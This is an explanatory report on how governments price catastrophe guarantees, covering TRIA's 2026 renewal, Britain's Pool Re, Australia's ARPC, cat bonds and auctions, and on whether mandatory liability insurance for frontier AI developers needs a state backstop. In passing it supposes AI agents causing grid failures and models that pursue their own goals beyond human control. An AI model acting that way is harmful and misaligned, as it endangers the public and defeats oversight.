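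In 2004 the economists Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei published a study of how share prices reacted to 13 events leading to TRIA's enactment. The reaction was mainly negative in industries that were supposed to benefit, including banking, construction, property trusts and utilities. For property and casualty insurers the law was at best neutral, since it took away their freedom not to offer terrorism cover. The economists suggested that investors may have expected better private solutions, or more generous federal help after an attack, if there were no law. The findings count against the view that everyone thought the economy could not manage without the programme. They are not strong evidence that private cover would have recovered by itself, because share prices move for many reasons over so few days.

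Even without a federal subsidy, premiums for the largest terrorist attacks would be based on terrorism models and the judgement of a few underwriters. Reinsurers told the Treasury that these models have improved but not been transformed. An unsubsidised premium would usefully show how much those underwriters were willing to risk on their judgement, but unlike a car insurance premium, it would not be based on decades of claims.

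### Renewal in 2026

Support for renewal is very broad. The Treasury argues that the private market still can't absorb the risk, and that a lapse could disrupt other kinds of insurance and delay building projects. State insurance regulators, insurers, brokers and property owners made similar arguments to the Treasury. An association of mutual insurers warned that a big increase in deductibles would make terrorism a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest firms. Most of these groups benefit from reinsurance they don't pay for in advance, so their estimates deserve caution, but the argument about smaller insurers may still be sound.

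Dissent in Congress is small and mostly about terms. When the House committee considered the bill in January, Representative John Rose of Tennessee proposed a five-year extension with a federal share of 70 percent and a trigger of $250 million. Under those terms, the insurer in the $1.4 billion example would have paid $700 million instead of $600 million. Rose also wanted a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The committee rejected the amendment 49 to 2. Others have argued at each renewal that the programme should end, since Congress created it for three years and it has lasted more than twenty. The Congressional Research Service finds little sign of the long-term private solution that those three years were meant to produce.

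A fee has a stronger case than a smaller federal share on information. Shrinking the federal share makes private premiums somewhat more sensitive to large attacks, but more insurers may also stop selling the cover, and where nobody sells it there is no premium to observe. A fee would leave private cover unchanged. Whether it revealed anything would depend on how the government set it, and a flat percentage would reveal no more than the current one does.

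The House passed its bill, H.R. 7128, on June 29, 2026, by 373 votes to 15. It would extend the programme to the end of 2034 and, from 2029, raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million. It would also require the Treasury to announce when it starts to consider certifying an attack, and to decide within 90 days of the announcement. The deadline would help policyholders whose claims depend on the decision.

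The Senate banking committee approved a separate bill, S. 4395, without opposition (Hemenway, 2026, *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor*), and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on September 28. It contains the same seven-year extension and no other changes. In early October the two chambers had not yet agreed on a single text, and Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, identified the thresholds as the difference.

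Neither bill changes the deductible, the 80 percent federal share or the cap, and neither charges insurers for federal coverage. If either becomes law, the government's part of the largest terrorism losses will have no price until at least 2035.

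## Ways to keep or recover a price for losses the state covers

Congress charges nothing in advance for the federal share of terrorism losses under TRIA, so that share has no price. Britain and Australia charge for their terrorism guarantees, and economists have proposed auctioning similar cover for natural disasters. A government can also leave part of the risk with investors, or publish its own estimate of the loss, as the US aviation regulator does for rocket launches. For banks, researchers have estimated the value of an unwritten guarantee by comparing the prices of two kinds of option. How much to trust any of these numbers depends mainly on who sets them and whether those people lose money when the numbers are wrong.

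### Charging for the guarantee

British insurers set up Pool Re, a reinsurer they own jointly, in 1993, when an IRA bombing campaign had left businesses in the major cities unable to buy building insurance. Each member insurer pays its own terrorism losses up to an agreed retention, and Pool Re pays the rest out of premiums collected from members. If Pool Re runs out of money, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs.

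In its annual report, Pool Re (2026) puts the money that would be spent before any Treasury loan at £13.1 billion.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Member insurers' retentions | £0.45 billion |
| Pool Re's investment fund | £7.44 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
| Investors in a catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Past fees that the Treasury holds to Pool Re's credit | £2.37 billion |
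| Treasury loans | Unlimited |

Pool Re pays for the Treasury's guarantee with half of the premium it collects from members and a quarter of its profit. In the year to March 2026, the premium share came to £131.9 million and the profit share to £101.2 million, a total of £233.1 million. The Treasury has never had to lend anything.

Members' premiums do follow risk to some extent. Pool Re sets them using a model of attack scenarios, whose frequencies it has reviewed with government, private firms and academics. Since April 2025 it has reinsured each member's whole portfolio under one contract, priced according to the member's exposure. Its 2022 price cut averaged 14 percent but reached 30 percent outside the cities, which fits a model that puts most of the danger in city centres. Pool Re also uses its prices to widen cover. About 95 percent of small and medium-sized firms have no terrorism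 insurance, and members now get a discount if they include it as standard in their policies for such firms.

An outsider can learn much less from the Treasury's fee. The Treasury takes half of the premium whether it covers minor damage or the destruction of a financial district. Members have chosen to bear more of the smaller losses themselves, raising their combined retentions from £275 million before April 2025 to £536 million a year later. That should eventually reduce Pool Re's premium income, and the Treasury's half with it, although the Treasury's risk has barely changed. So far, premium income has held steady at £266.7 million.

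The profit share in the Treasury's fee depends mostly on financial markets. Pool Re's investments earned £493.5 million in 2025–26, nearly twice its premium income. The fee rose by £17.7 million that year, and £14.8 million of that came from the profit share. A good year for bonds therefore raises the fee and makes the guarantee look more expensive.

Because the guarantee has no limit, it has no rate on line. To calculate one, an analyst has to invent a maximum loss, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose the analyst ignores the profit share and treats the £131.9 million as the price of covering losses above the £10.7 billion that private parties would pay. If the maximum loss is £50 billion, the rate on line is 0.34 percent, or about 1 in 300. If it is £100 billion, the rate is 0.15 percent, or about 1 in 680.

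The guarantee is also partly a loan. HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025) requires Pool Re to repay the difference if the Treasury pays out more than all the fees it has ever received, with interest at two percentage points above the overnight bank rate. Pool Re has to pay only while its reserves exceed £1 billion. A year's debt lapses if Pool Re has been unable to pay it by December of the fourth year, but the Treasury may count the same payout again when calculating what Pool Re owes for later years.

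Suppose attacks cost the scheme £20 billion. Insurers, investors and Pool Re's fund would pay £10.7 billion, and the Treasury would return the £2.4 billion of past fees and lend the remaining £6.9 billion. Pool Re would need 26 years to repay the loan if it used all its current premium income and paid no interest. Part of the Treasury's fee therefore pays for credit and part for the risk that Pool Re never repays, but nobody states the split.

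Australia's pool is broadly similar. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a government body, reinsures terrorism losses on commercial property, and its charges vary by location. According to ARPC, 231 insurers paid it A$413 million in 2024–25. The highest tier, which covers property in the central business districts of major cities, brought in A$83 million, and the next tier A$245 million. Because each insurer pays a percentage of the premium on the underlying policy, the charges rise whenever fire or storm cover becomes more expensive, as many American terrorism charges do.

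The Australian government guarantees A$10 billion of the pool's losses. ARPC also bought A$2.15 billion of private cover for 2025 (Wells 2025, *ARPC completes 2025 terrorism retrocession program with smaller limit*). It reduced the amount that year because of its view of the risk and of value for money. Because the government's guarantee has a limit, its fee could be expressed as a rate on line, the annual fee divided by the limit. Each A$10 million a year would add 0.1 percentage points. But ARPC pays the government dividends as well as fees, and the government both owns and guarantees the pool, so it can move money between fees and dividends without any change in the risk.

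In both countries, the charges inside the pool contain more information than the charge for the guarantee. Both countries' charges also improve on the fee for the old American nuclear indemnity, which depended only on a reactor's power. But neither government has to find a buyer at the price it sets, and no competitor can undercut it.

### Selling the guarantee at auction

An auction would use buyers' bids, rather than the government's formula, to set the price. Lewis and Murdock (1996), in *The Role of Government Contracts in Discretionary Reinsurance Markets for Natural Disasters*, proposed that the US government sell reinsurance contracts for very large hurricanes and earthquakes, in a layer above what private reinsurers would cover. The contracts would pay out based on the whole industry's losses from a disaster. One version of the plan set the layer at $25 billion to $50 billion.

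Tying payment to industry losses prevents an insurer from increasing its payout by writing bad policies or settling claims carelessly. *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance Contracts against Catastrophic Loss*, by Cummins, Lewis and Phillips, works out how to price these contracts. It also summarises Lewis and Murdock's earlier argument that a general federal reinsurance programme would suffer from careless behaviour by insured companies, from the riskiest companies joining first, and from other ways of shifting losses onto the government.

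The government would hold an auction every year and refuse to sell below a reserve price, which it would set high enough to cover expected claims so that taxpayers would not lose money on average. If a disaster came early, the Treasury would borrow to pay the claims and recover the money from later premiums. Private reinsurers cannot easily spread losses over decades, so the government could charge less than they would and still break even.

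Suppose such an auction sold a contract that pays $1 million for every $1 billion by which industry losses exceed $25 billion, up to $25 million. A price of $500,000 would be a rate on line of 2 percent. This would suggest that bidders put the average chance of a loss in that layer at no more than about 1 in 50, unless they had reasons to overpay. The estimate would cover a layer that has no private price, and it would come from people who lose money if they are wrong.

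Having too few bidders could badly distort the price. If insurers' valuations of the contract are spread evenly between 1 and 3 percent and the winner pays the second-highest bid, the price averages 2.64 percent with ten bidders and 1.67 percent with two. A drop from ten bidders to two would therefore make the risk appear to have fallen by more than a third, even though no insurer had changed its opinion.

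A reserve price protects taxpayers from such low bids but hides some of the information in the bids. If the reserve is 2.5 percent and there are two bidders, nobody buys in 56 percent of auctions. In another 38 percent, only one bidder is willing to pay the reserve, so the contract sells at a price the government set. The bidders set the price in the remaining 6 percent. With ten bidders, they set it about three-quarters of the time.

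Even with many bidders, an auction price reflects what cover is worth to them, which can differ from the expected loss. Insurers short of capital after a disaster would bid more for the same risk, while firms that expect free relief, or that could not pay the damages anyway, would bid less. The proposal suits disasters better than accidents at particular companies, because many insurers face the same hurricane and can bid for the same contract.

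*Federal Reinsurance for Disasters*, a 2002 Congressional Budget Office report, considered federal reinsurance for natural disasters and terrorism. Congress never enacted auctions for this reinsurance, and when it created TRIA later that year, it charged insurers no premium for the coverage. The case for auctions therefore rests on theory, with no record of how many bidders they would have attracted.

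### Leaving a slice with investors

The state can also leave a small part of the risk with private investors and see what they charge. Pool Re does this with catastrophe bonds, which it issues through a company called Baltic PCC. If terrorism losses reach a set level, Pool Re keeps some or all of the investors' money to pay claims.

The table combines figures from Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2025-1)*, Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2026-1)* and Insurance Business' *Pool Re launches new cat bond to expand private terrorism risk coverage*. The modelled loss is the average share of the bond that investors would lose per year, according to a risk model.

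| Bond | Size | Spread | Modelled loss | Spread divided by modelled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £75 million | 5.9% | 2.71% | 2.18 |
| 2022 | £100 million | 5.5% | 2.38% | 2.31 |
| 2025 | £100 million | 5.9% | 2.54% | 2.32 |
| 2026 | £100 million | 5.5% | 2.52% | 2.18 |

The 2026 bond starts to pay when Pool Re's losses over a year exceed £700 million, and investors lose all their money if losses reach £1 billion. The modeled chance of losses reaching £700 million is 2.73 percent a year. In those years, investors would lose an average of about 92 percent of their money, which implies that most such years would go well past £1 billion. The 2025 bond covers the same layer, and together the two bonds fill two-thirds of it.

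Pool Re's claims record can't confirm the model. The pool has paid a total of £634 million for all 13 certified events since 1993, so claims can't have reached £700 million in any year. Even if the annual chance of reaching that amount had been 2.73 percent throughout, there would have been a 40 percent probability of no such year.

Investors have a stronger incentive than the Treasury to get the price right, and they have charged between 2.2 and 2.3 times the modelled loss every time. They may broadly accept the model, or they may have no better information and simply apply the usual multiple. Either way, prices would be just as steady if the model were badly wrong.

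Some changes in the spread have little to do with terrorism. Between the 2025 and 2026 bonds, the spread fell by 0.4 percentage points, although the modelled loss hardly changed and Britain raised its official threat level to "Severe". Pool Re's chief underwriting officer attributed the lower spread to investors' growing confidence in the structure, and spreads on other catastrophe bonds were falling too. Pool Re also got a risk-adjusted price cut of 14 percent on its £2.75 billion of private reinsurance, which Artemis reports it placed with 65 companies.

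Pool Re's private reinsurance gives a market price for much more cover than the bonds do. Pool Re spent £52.2 million on it in 2025–26, about 1.9 percent of the £2.75 billion limit. This is an average over a wide layer, so it does not show how the price changes as losses get larger.

The most serious limitation of the Baltic bonds is that they stop at £1 billion, while Treasury loans begin above £13 billion, so the bonds' spread provides almost no evidence about the losses that the state covers. Extending the bonds to those losses would be simple in principle. Pool Re could sell investors a 1 percent share of the losses between £13 billion and £23 billion, as a £100 million bond, and leave the other 99 percent with the Treasury.

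As with the American wind bonds, most of the spread would be loading. The four existing bonds paid about three percentage points more than their modelled losses. If investors wanted the same extra return on bonds covering more extreme losses, a bond with a 1-in-1,000 chance of loss would pay 3.1 percent and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance would pay 3.01 percent. Such risks would be easier to tell apart if two bonds were sold on the same day, one covering losses just above the other's, because much of the loading should be common to both and the difference between their spreads would mostly reflect risk. A sudden rise in a traded bond's spread could also be a warning, provided that the spreads on other catastrophe bonds had not risen with it.

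At 3.1 percent, a £100 million bond would cost £3.1 million a year, just over 1 percent of what Pool Re pays the Treasury. It also would not require tens of billions of pounds of capital, as a bigger private layer would.

### Publishing an official estimate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates a "maximum probable loss" for each commercial rocket launch it licenses. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. For government property at the launch site, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

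The estimate determines how much insurance the launch company must hold. The requirement is capped at $500 million for harm to the public and $100 million for government property, and the cap is lower if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. If claims from the public exceed the insurance, the government may pay the excess, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices (roughly $4 billion today), if Congress approves the money. The company is responsible for anything above that.

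A premium is evidence about how likely losses of a known size are. The FAA fixes the probability and estimates the size of the loss, which capped premiums leave out. Its analysts model how a rocket might fail, where the debris would land and how many people it could hit, and then put a cost on the casualties and damage.

Suppose the FAA sets a maximum probable loss of $150 million for a launch and estimates the chance of a larger loss at below 1 in 10 million. The government's $4 billion layer then has an expected cost of at most $400, and the launch company could argue that it gets almost nothing from the guarantee. If the FAA has underestimated the chance a thousandfold, the expected cost could be as much as $400,000, and the company would be getting a valuable guarantee for free.

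The launch record can't show which is right. If each launch has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a loss above the estimate, a thousand launches would have only a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing one. No one at the FAA loses money if the figure is too low, either. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) reported that the agency was still using a 1988 cost of $3 million per casualty. Adjusting for inflation alone would have nearly doubled it by then. An insurer that left its prices unchanged for so long would probably have noticed the problem, because claims would have exceeded its premiums.

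The insurance required for a launch is also capped, at $500 million, so someone who sees only the requirement cannot tell a launch with an estimated loss of $600 million from one estimated at $3 billion. Publishing the full estimate would fix this. Estimates at several probabilities would also help, because a single figure at 1 in 10 million doesn't show how fast losses grow beyond it.

Despite these weaknesses, an official estimate has advantages over a market price. It can be made before a market exists, and it applies to a single launch of a particular rocket from a particular site. Insurers can use it to price the private layer, and critics can examine its assumptions, which they cannot do with an underwriter's judgement.

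### Comparing two prices

Governments rarely put a promise to rescue banks in writing, so they have no explicit guarantee to charge for, auction or value. In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (2016), Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh inferred the value of such a promise from the market for put options on stocks. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it works as insurance against a crash.

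An investor can insure a group of banks by buying a basket of puts, one on each bank, or a single put on an index of the group. The basket pays whenever any of the banks crashes, while the index put pays only if the group as a whole falls far enough. The basket is always worth at least as much as the index put with the matching strike price, because it pays whenever the index put does and in other cases too.

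An example shows why a guarantee widens the gap between the price of the basket and the price of the index put. Two banks' shares are worth $100 each, and a share falls to $20 if its bank fails. The basket insures each share at $60, and the index put insures the pair at $120. Each bank has a 2 percent chance of failing alone, and there is a 3 percent chance that both fail.

If only one bank fails, the basket pays $40 and the index put pays nothing, because the pair is still worth $120. If both fail, each pays $80. The expected payouts are $4.00 for the basket and $2.40 for the index put, a gap of $1.60, or 1.3 cents per dollar insured.

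Now suppose investors believe that the government would let one bank fail but would rescue the other if both were about to fail. The basket pays $40 in a joint crisis instead of $80, and its expected payout falls to $2.80. The index put never pays, so it is worth nothing, and the gap is now $2.80, or 2.3 cents per dollar. Even without a written promise, the expected rescue has changed the two prices by different amounts.

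Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh made this comparison for the US financial sector, using options on an exchange-traded fund that tracks the sector and options on the firms in the fund. In their 2011 working paper, the gap for puts that pay only after a severe fall rose from 0.8 cents per dollar insured before the financial crisis to 3.8 cents during it. The gap peaked at 12.5 cents in March 2009, or 70 percent of the price of the index put. Bank shares moved more closely together during the crisis, which should have narrowed the gap by making the index put more valuable relative to the basket.

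Other explanations for the gap are less convincing. Options on single banks trade less than options on the index, and scarcity might have raised their price, but the researchers found that trading costs were too small to explain the gap and that it did not widen in the same way in other industries. Fear that sellers of index puts would default in a crash could have made those puts cheaper, but they trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands behind each contract and collects collateral every day. The 2008 ban on short-selling bank shares was too brief to explain a gap that lasted much longer.

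In their most persuasive test, the gap grew after government announcements that made a rescue of the sector more likely and shrank after announcements that made one less likely. Trading costs alone do not easily explain this pattern. The test is weaker evidence against the possibility that dealers lacked the money to trade the gap away, because the announcements also affected dealers' finances.

The gap can be measured directly, but estimating the total value of the guarantee from it requires a model. In the working paper's model, the expected rescue accounted for as much as half of the financial sector's market value during the crisis. That figure depends on assumptions about how often financial disasters happen and how bad they are, so it is much less certain than the option prices. It also measures only the benefit to shareholders. A rescue helps banks' lenders too, often more than it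 helps shareholders, and the amount it costs taxpayers is different from either benefit.

The method requires markets for both the guaranteed and the unguaranteed risk, with similar terms. American terrorism insurance comes close because insurers sell policies both inside and outside TRIA, though the Treasury does not collect data on the limits of the policies outside it. Nuclear liability has no unguaranteed market to compare, since Price-Anderson covers every large reactor.

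### How the designs rank

The ranking gives most weight to information about the losses that the state itself would pay, then to cost and practicability.

| Rank and design | What an outsider could learn | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investors hold a slice of the state's layer | An upper bound on the chance of loss, and warning of changes | About £3 million a year for a £100 million bond | Investors need a model they are willing to rely on |
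| 2. Official estimate for each activity | The size of loss at a stated probability | Staff and modelling | Nobody loses money if it is wrong |
| 3. Comparing two prices | What the guarantee is worth to those who benefit from it | Almost nothing | Few markets have a matching pair |
| 4. Auction | What bidders would pay for the layer | Running the auction, and the risk of selling too cheaply | Too few bidders |
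| 5. Fee set by formula | Very little | None, and it raises money | None, since two countries already do it |

The first two designs work best together, because a bond's spread means little without a modelled loss to compare it with, and the modelled loss is only an opinion until someone risks money on it. If the state published its estimate and then sold a small slice of the risk, investors who thought the estimate too low would demand a spread that was an unusually high multiple of it, as long as they had some independent view of the risk. They might have no such view of a new hazard, and the bond might then not sell at any sensible price. The official estimate would have to come first, and proposals to price AI risk from surveys of experts face the same difficulty.

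Auctions would rank above price comparisons where dozens of insurers face the same hazard, as they do with hurricanes. The formula fee ranks last only for the information it provides, and it also raises money before a loss. Pool Re's payments have given British taxpayers £2.37 billion towards the cost of a terrorist attack, while the American government has collected nothing in advance.

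## Whether compulsory AI liability insurance would need a state layer

A law could require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to insure against harm their models do to other people. Insurers could cover a small requirement from their own capital. A state layer would be needed only if the law required more cover than insurers would sell and developers could not pay the difference themselves.

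### What insurers cover now

Frontier developers already hold ordinary business policies. Trout's December 2025 article describes these policies but doesn't give any developer's coverage limits. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a customer sues over a faulty product, such as an AI agent that introduces a bug into the customer's code. General liability insurance may pay if an agent built into a physical product injures someone. Insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations.

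Most of this cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent in March 2026. Insurers have started to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed a generative AI exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms.

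The standard wording defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content, including text, images and code. This definition covers both a chatbot and an agent that moves money or changes software, though the agent can do far more damage.

Some insurers now sell AI-specific policies that cover failures such as invented answers, leaked data and intellectual property infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive and scarce, and expect the largest business users to want ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

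Existing policies would help little after a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also pay much less for a single error than their total limit suggests. If an AI agent wrongly shut down a regional power grid and did $5 billion of harm, the developer's ordinary policies would probably pay nothing. A $50 million AI policy would cover 1 percent of the loss, even without an exclusion for infrastructure.

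Further exclusions could push more of the risk onto developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses buy access to, so one defective model could lead to claims from thousands of insured customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model. A bank with such a policy would have to pay for the loss itself or sue the developer, so the size of the developer's cover would matter more.

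### How much catastrophic cover insurers might sell

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that if a law required no more than a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, a few specialist insurers might sell it for about 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At that rate, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Typical cyber cover costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit, so the rate for AI would be at least twelve times as high. Trout expects the supply to fail if the law required much more than $500 million.

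These figures are rough. Trout does not say how many insurers gave an opinion, and what they said in conversation does not commit them to anything. Trout's employer also sells AI insurance and could gain from a law that requires developers to buy it, although it did not fund the article. Still, the estimate looks plausible compared with the nuclear market, where insurers sell at most $500 million of coverage per site after almost seventy years of experience.

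Insurers have more capital than this suggests. Trout estimates that a company could assemble at most about $20 billion of property and liability cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and some companies hold several. Trout and colleagues also think private insurers could cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions, though with some strain. The gap between $500 million and $20 billion is therefore mostly due to insurers' unwillingness to provide more cover.

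Insurers have good reasons to be unwilling to sell this cover. They have no useful claims history for AI catastrophes and almost no court decisions on who would be liable. They would also have very few customers. If five developers each bought $500 million of cover at 6 to 10 percent, insurers would collect $150 million to $250 million a year, and one full claim would use up two to just over three years of premiums.

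Insurers may become more willing to cover AI risks. Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and help set safety standards. But that forecast is about policies for businesses that use AI agents. They expect that covering the worst harms a developer's models could cause will require new institutions.

### A mandate of $2 billion

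Trout proposes a law that would require much more cover than insurers now seem ready to sell. It would apply only to the few frontier developers, each of which would have to carry about $2 billion or more for specific catastrophic harms. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or accidents that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact. Only insurers with a strong financial rating would qualify, and a developer could not use its own captive insurer.

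Trout contrasts this with a mandate that would make many firms insure against ordinary accidents, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete to sell that cover but exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would insure themselves through captives, and no outsider would examine their risks.

Because the market would not supply $2 billion of cover, Trout wants lawmakers to offer developers the chance to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would return surplus premiums to them. Lawmakers would also threaten that, if developers could not agree on one, the state could make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a compulsory pool that would sell the cover at a higher price.

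Neither arrangement needs public money. If the rate of 6 to 10 percent still applied at the higher limit, cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. A mutual of five developers would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year, so it could pay one full claim from premiums after two to three and a half years without losses. Until then, its members would have to put in capital or promise to pay if a claim came early, which they could probably afford. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, above $65 billion at the end of July. A $200 million premium would be about 0.3 percent of that.

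Under this proposal, the state would require developers to buy insurance and would keep the threat of a compulsory pool credible. Trout leaves the design of a government backstop to later research.

The mandate's benefit is less obvious, since the largest developers could pay $2 billion without insurance. Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem, which reverses the emphasis of the 2024 papers. The case for the mandate now rests on competition. Developers racing for market share gain little from safety research that rivals can copy, so they probably do too little of it. A single insurer covering all of them could inspect each one and pay for research that helps them all.

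The five owners of a mutual could also agree to hold one another to lax standards. Trout's model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American utilities. It requires its members to join the industry's inspection institute and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. But the nuclear regulator can also shut down a plant, and Trout accepts that the threat of government action helped keep the utilities' own standards high. A mutual for AI developers would probably need a regulator with similar powers behind it.

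### What the state would pay and charge

Trout's two papers from 2024 include a state layer. The first, on insurable losses, proposes making the developer alone liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the weapon or infrastructure involved. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove the developer was careless. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it.

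Trout suggests, without fixing the cap, that one much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care. Trout later thought that no company could insure more than about $20 billion, and expects insurers to stop selling cover at about $500 million. Developers therefore could not comply with a duty to insure up to a cap near $200 billion unless the state or the industry provided nearly all the cover.

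The argument for a cap also depends on whether the same precautions prevent both moderate and extreme accidents. If testing a model for dangerous abilities makes both less likely, a developer that could owe $200 billion already has ample reason to test. But preventing the worst accidents may require separate precautions, such as ways to keep control of a model that pursues its own goals, and a cap weakens the financial incentive to take them.

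The second paper covers losses that nobody can insure, up to and including human extinction. It would require any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to join a government indemnity programme. Trout prefers indemnity to state reinsurance because the government would then deal directly with the companies that create the risk. For each training run, the developer would pay a fee that rises with the computing power used and depends on a survey of experts' risk estimates.

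If the survey put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from one model at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $100 million. The government would spend some of the money on safety research by adding to developers' own contributions, and it would add more to projects that more developers chose to support. Trout does not say at what size of loss private cover would stop and the indemnity would begin.

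Under the July 2026 proposal, private insurers would pay first, the industry as a group would pay next, and the government would pay the excess. Trout and colleagues suggest that a developers' mutual could provide much of the industry's share and that catastrophe bonds could add a little. The proportions in their diagram of the layers are only illustrative, so it gives legislators no dollar amounts to adopt.

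In return for its promise, the government could impose security and transparency requirements. It could also charge premiums and use them to manage disruption caused by AI. Trout and colleagues add that it could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, for example on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Private evaluators could not produce such scores, so the scores may be more useful to insurers than the money.

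The proposed structure follows Price-Anderson, but Congress has not promised any particular amount above that scheme's cap. A guaranteed state layer for AI would therefore give developers more than American law now gives the owners of large reactors.

The group behind the proposal includes employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could benefit if taxpayers bore the largest losses. Trout and colleagues say that co-authorship does not mean agreement with every claim or support from an author's employer, so the proposal is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic wants from the state.

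### Three sizes of loss

The table compares four arrangements, assuming five developers of equal size, one of which causes the whole loss. The mutual has a limit of $2 billion, and its members share any excess equally through retrospective premiums.

| Arrangement | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss | Loss beyond any state's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of $500 million | Insurers pay half, the developer pays half | Insurers pay 0.5 percent | Insurers pay a negligible share |
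| Developers' mutual | The mutual pays everything | The mutual pays 2 percent and each member owes $19.6 billion | The members fail |
| Developer's own assets | Enough for any large developer | Enough for the richest few, doubtful for the rest | Far too little |
| State layer above $2 billion | The state pays nothing | The state pays $98 billion | The state cannot pay |

A $1 billion loss does not require a state layer if the developer is large, because insurers seem willing to cover up to half of it and the developer could pay the rest. Small developers could not afford that much cover. Mistral, a French developer, had annualised revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025, according to Trout, and a $500 million policy would have cost at least that much. Trout proposes scaling the required cover to a developer's activity, which would avoid the need for a subsidy.

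Whether a developer could pay a $100 billion liability depends heavily on which company it is. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout wrote. They could pay in principle, unless they had put their AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, as many reactor owners do with their plants. Trout judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most companies that do little except AI, but that judgement has quickly become dated. In mid-2025, $20 billion equalled ten years of Anthropic's revenue. On the Reuters figure, it is less than four months of revenue, and $100 billion is about eighteen months.

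However, a developer's revenue is not all profit, and it might disappear after a disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could make investors withdraw and businesses stop using the technology. The developer's shares and software would then be worth least when victims needed the money.

A mutual that collects after the event has the same weakness, and it has few members to share the cost. A $100 billion accident would leave each of the five owing $19.6 billion, or the other four owing $24.5 billion each if the developer at fault went bankrupt. Spread over seven years, as the nuclear payments are, the $19.6 billion share would be $2.8 billion a year, or about 4 percent of revenue for a company of Anthropic's present size. A company could afford that if its customers stayed. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors shut for several years, so a pool of their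 owners would have had to find the money while most of their plants earned nothing.

Retrospective premiums may also do little to make members cooperate before a loss, as Trout observes of American utilities before Three Mile Island. Catastrophe bonds avoid the risk that members cannot pay, because investors put up the money in advance, but these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

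Some role for the state therefore seems hard to avoid in a $100 billion loss, but the state need not cover the whole excess. Victims would need money within weeks, while the mutual's members could pay only over years. The state could lend the difference, as the British Treasury has promised to do for Pool Re, and recover the money from the members' later payments. If all five developers survived, taxpayers would lose little. If two failed and the others paid only their original shares, taxpayers would lose about $39 billion, compared with $98 billion if the state covered everything above $2 billion.

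Trout and colleagues also argue that a backstop would protect the wider economy. They estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which only $56 billion was loss of life and property. Much of the rest came from fear, and the withdrawal of insurance held back building and aviation. They think an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years. A state layer agreed in advance could keep insurers in the market after such a disaster.

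A state layer could not compensate people for most of that lost output, which liability insurance would not cover. The argument also does not prove that the layer has to exist beforehand, because Congress could create one after a disaster, as it did with TRIA. Until it did, businesses would be unable to buy cover, and for terrorism that lasted more than a year.

Some losses would be too large for any government to indemnify. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone, and an engineered pandemic could be worse. Trout accepts that governments are judgment-proof against a threat to human survival, and describes the fees as a kind of tax on risk. For a 1-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the tax would be $10 million per training run. It could discourage dangerous projects and pay for research, but it could not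 compensate the victims.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed doing this through the courts. A developer that caused a smaller accident of a kind that might have ended in catastrophe would pay extra, punitive damages. Trout objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages, that suitable warning accidents may be rare, and that juries would estimate the link to a larger catastrophe inconsistently. The fee can be charged without waiting for a warning accident, but it depends on experts' guesses about events that have never happened.

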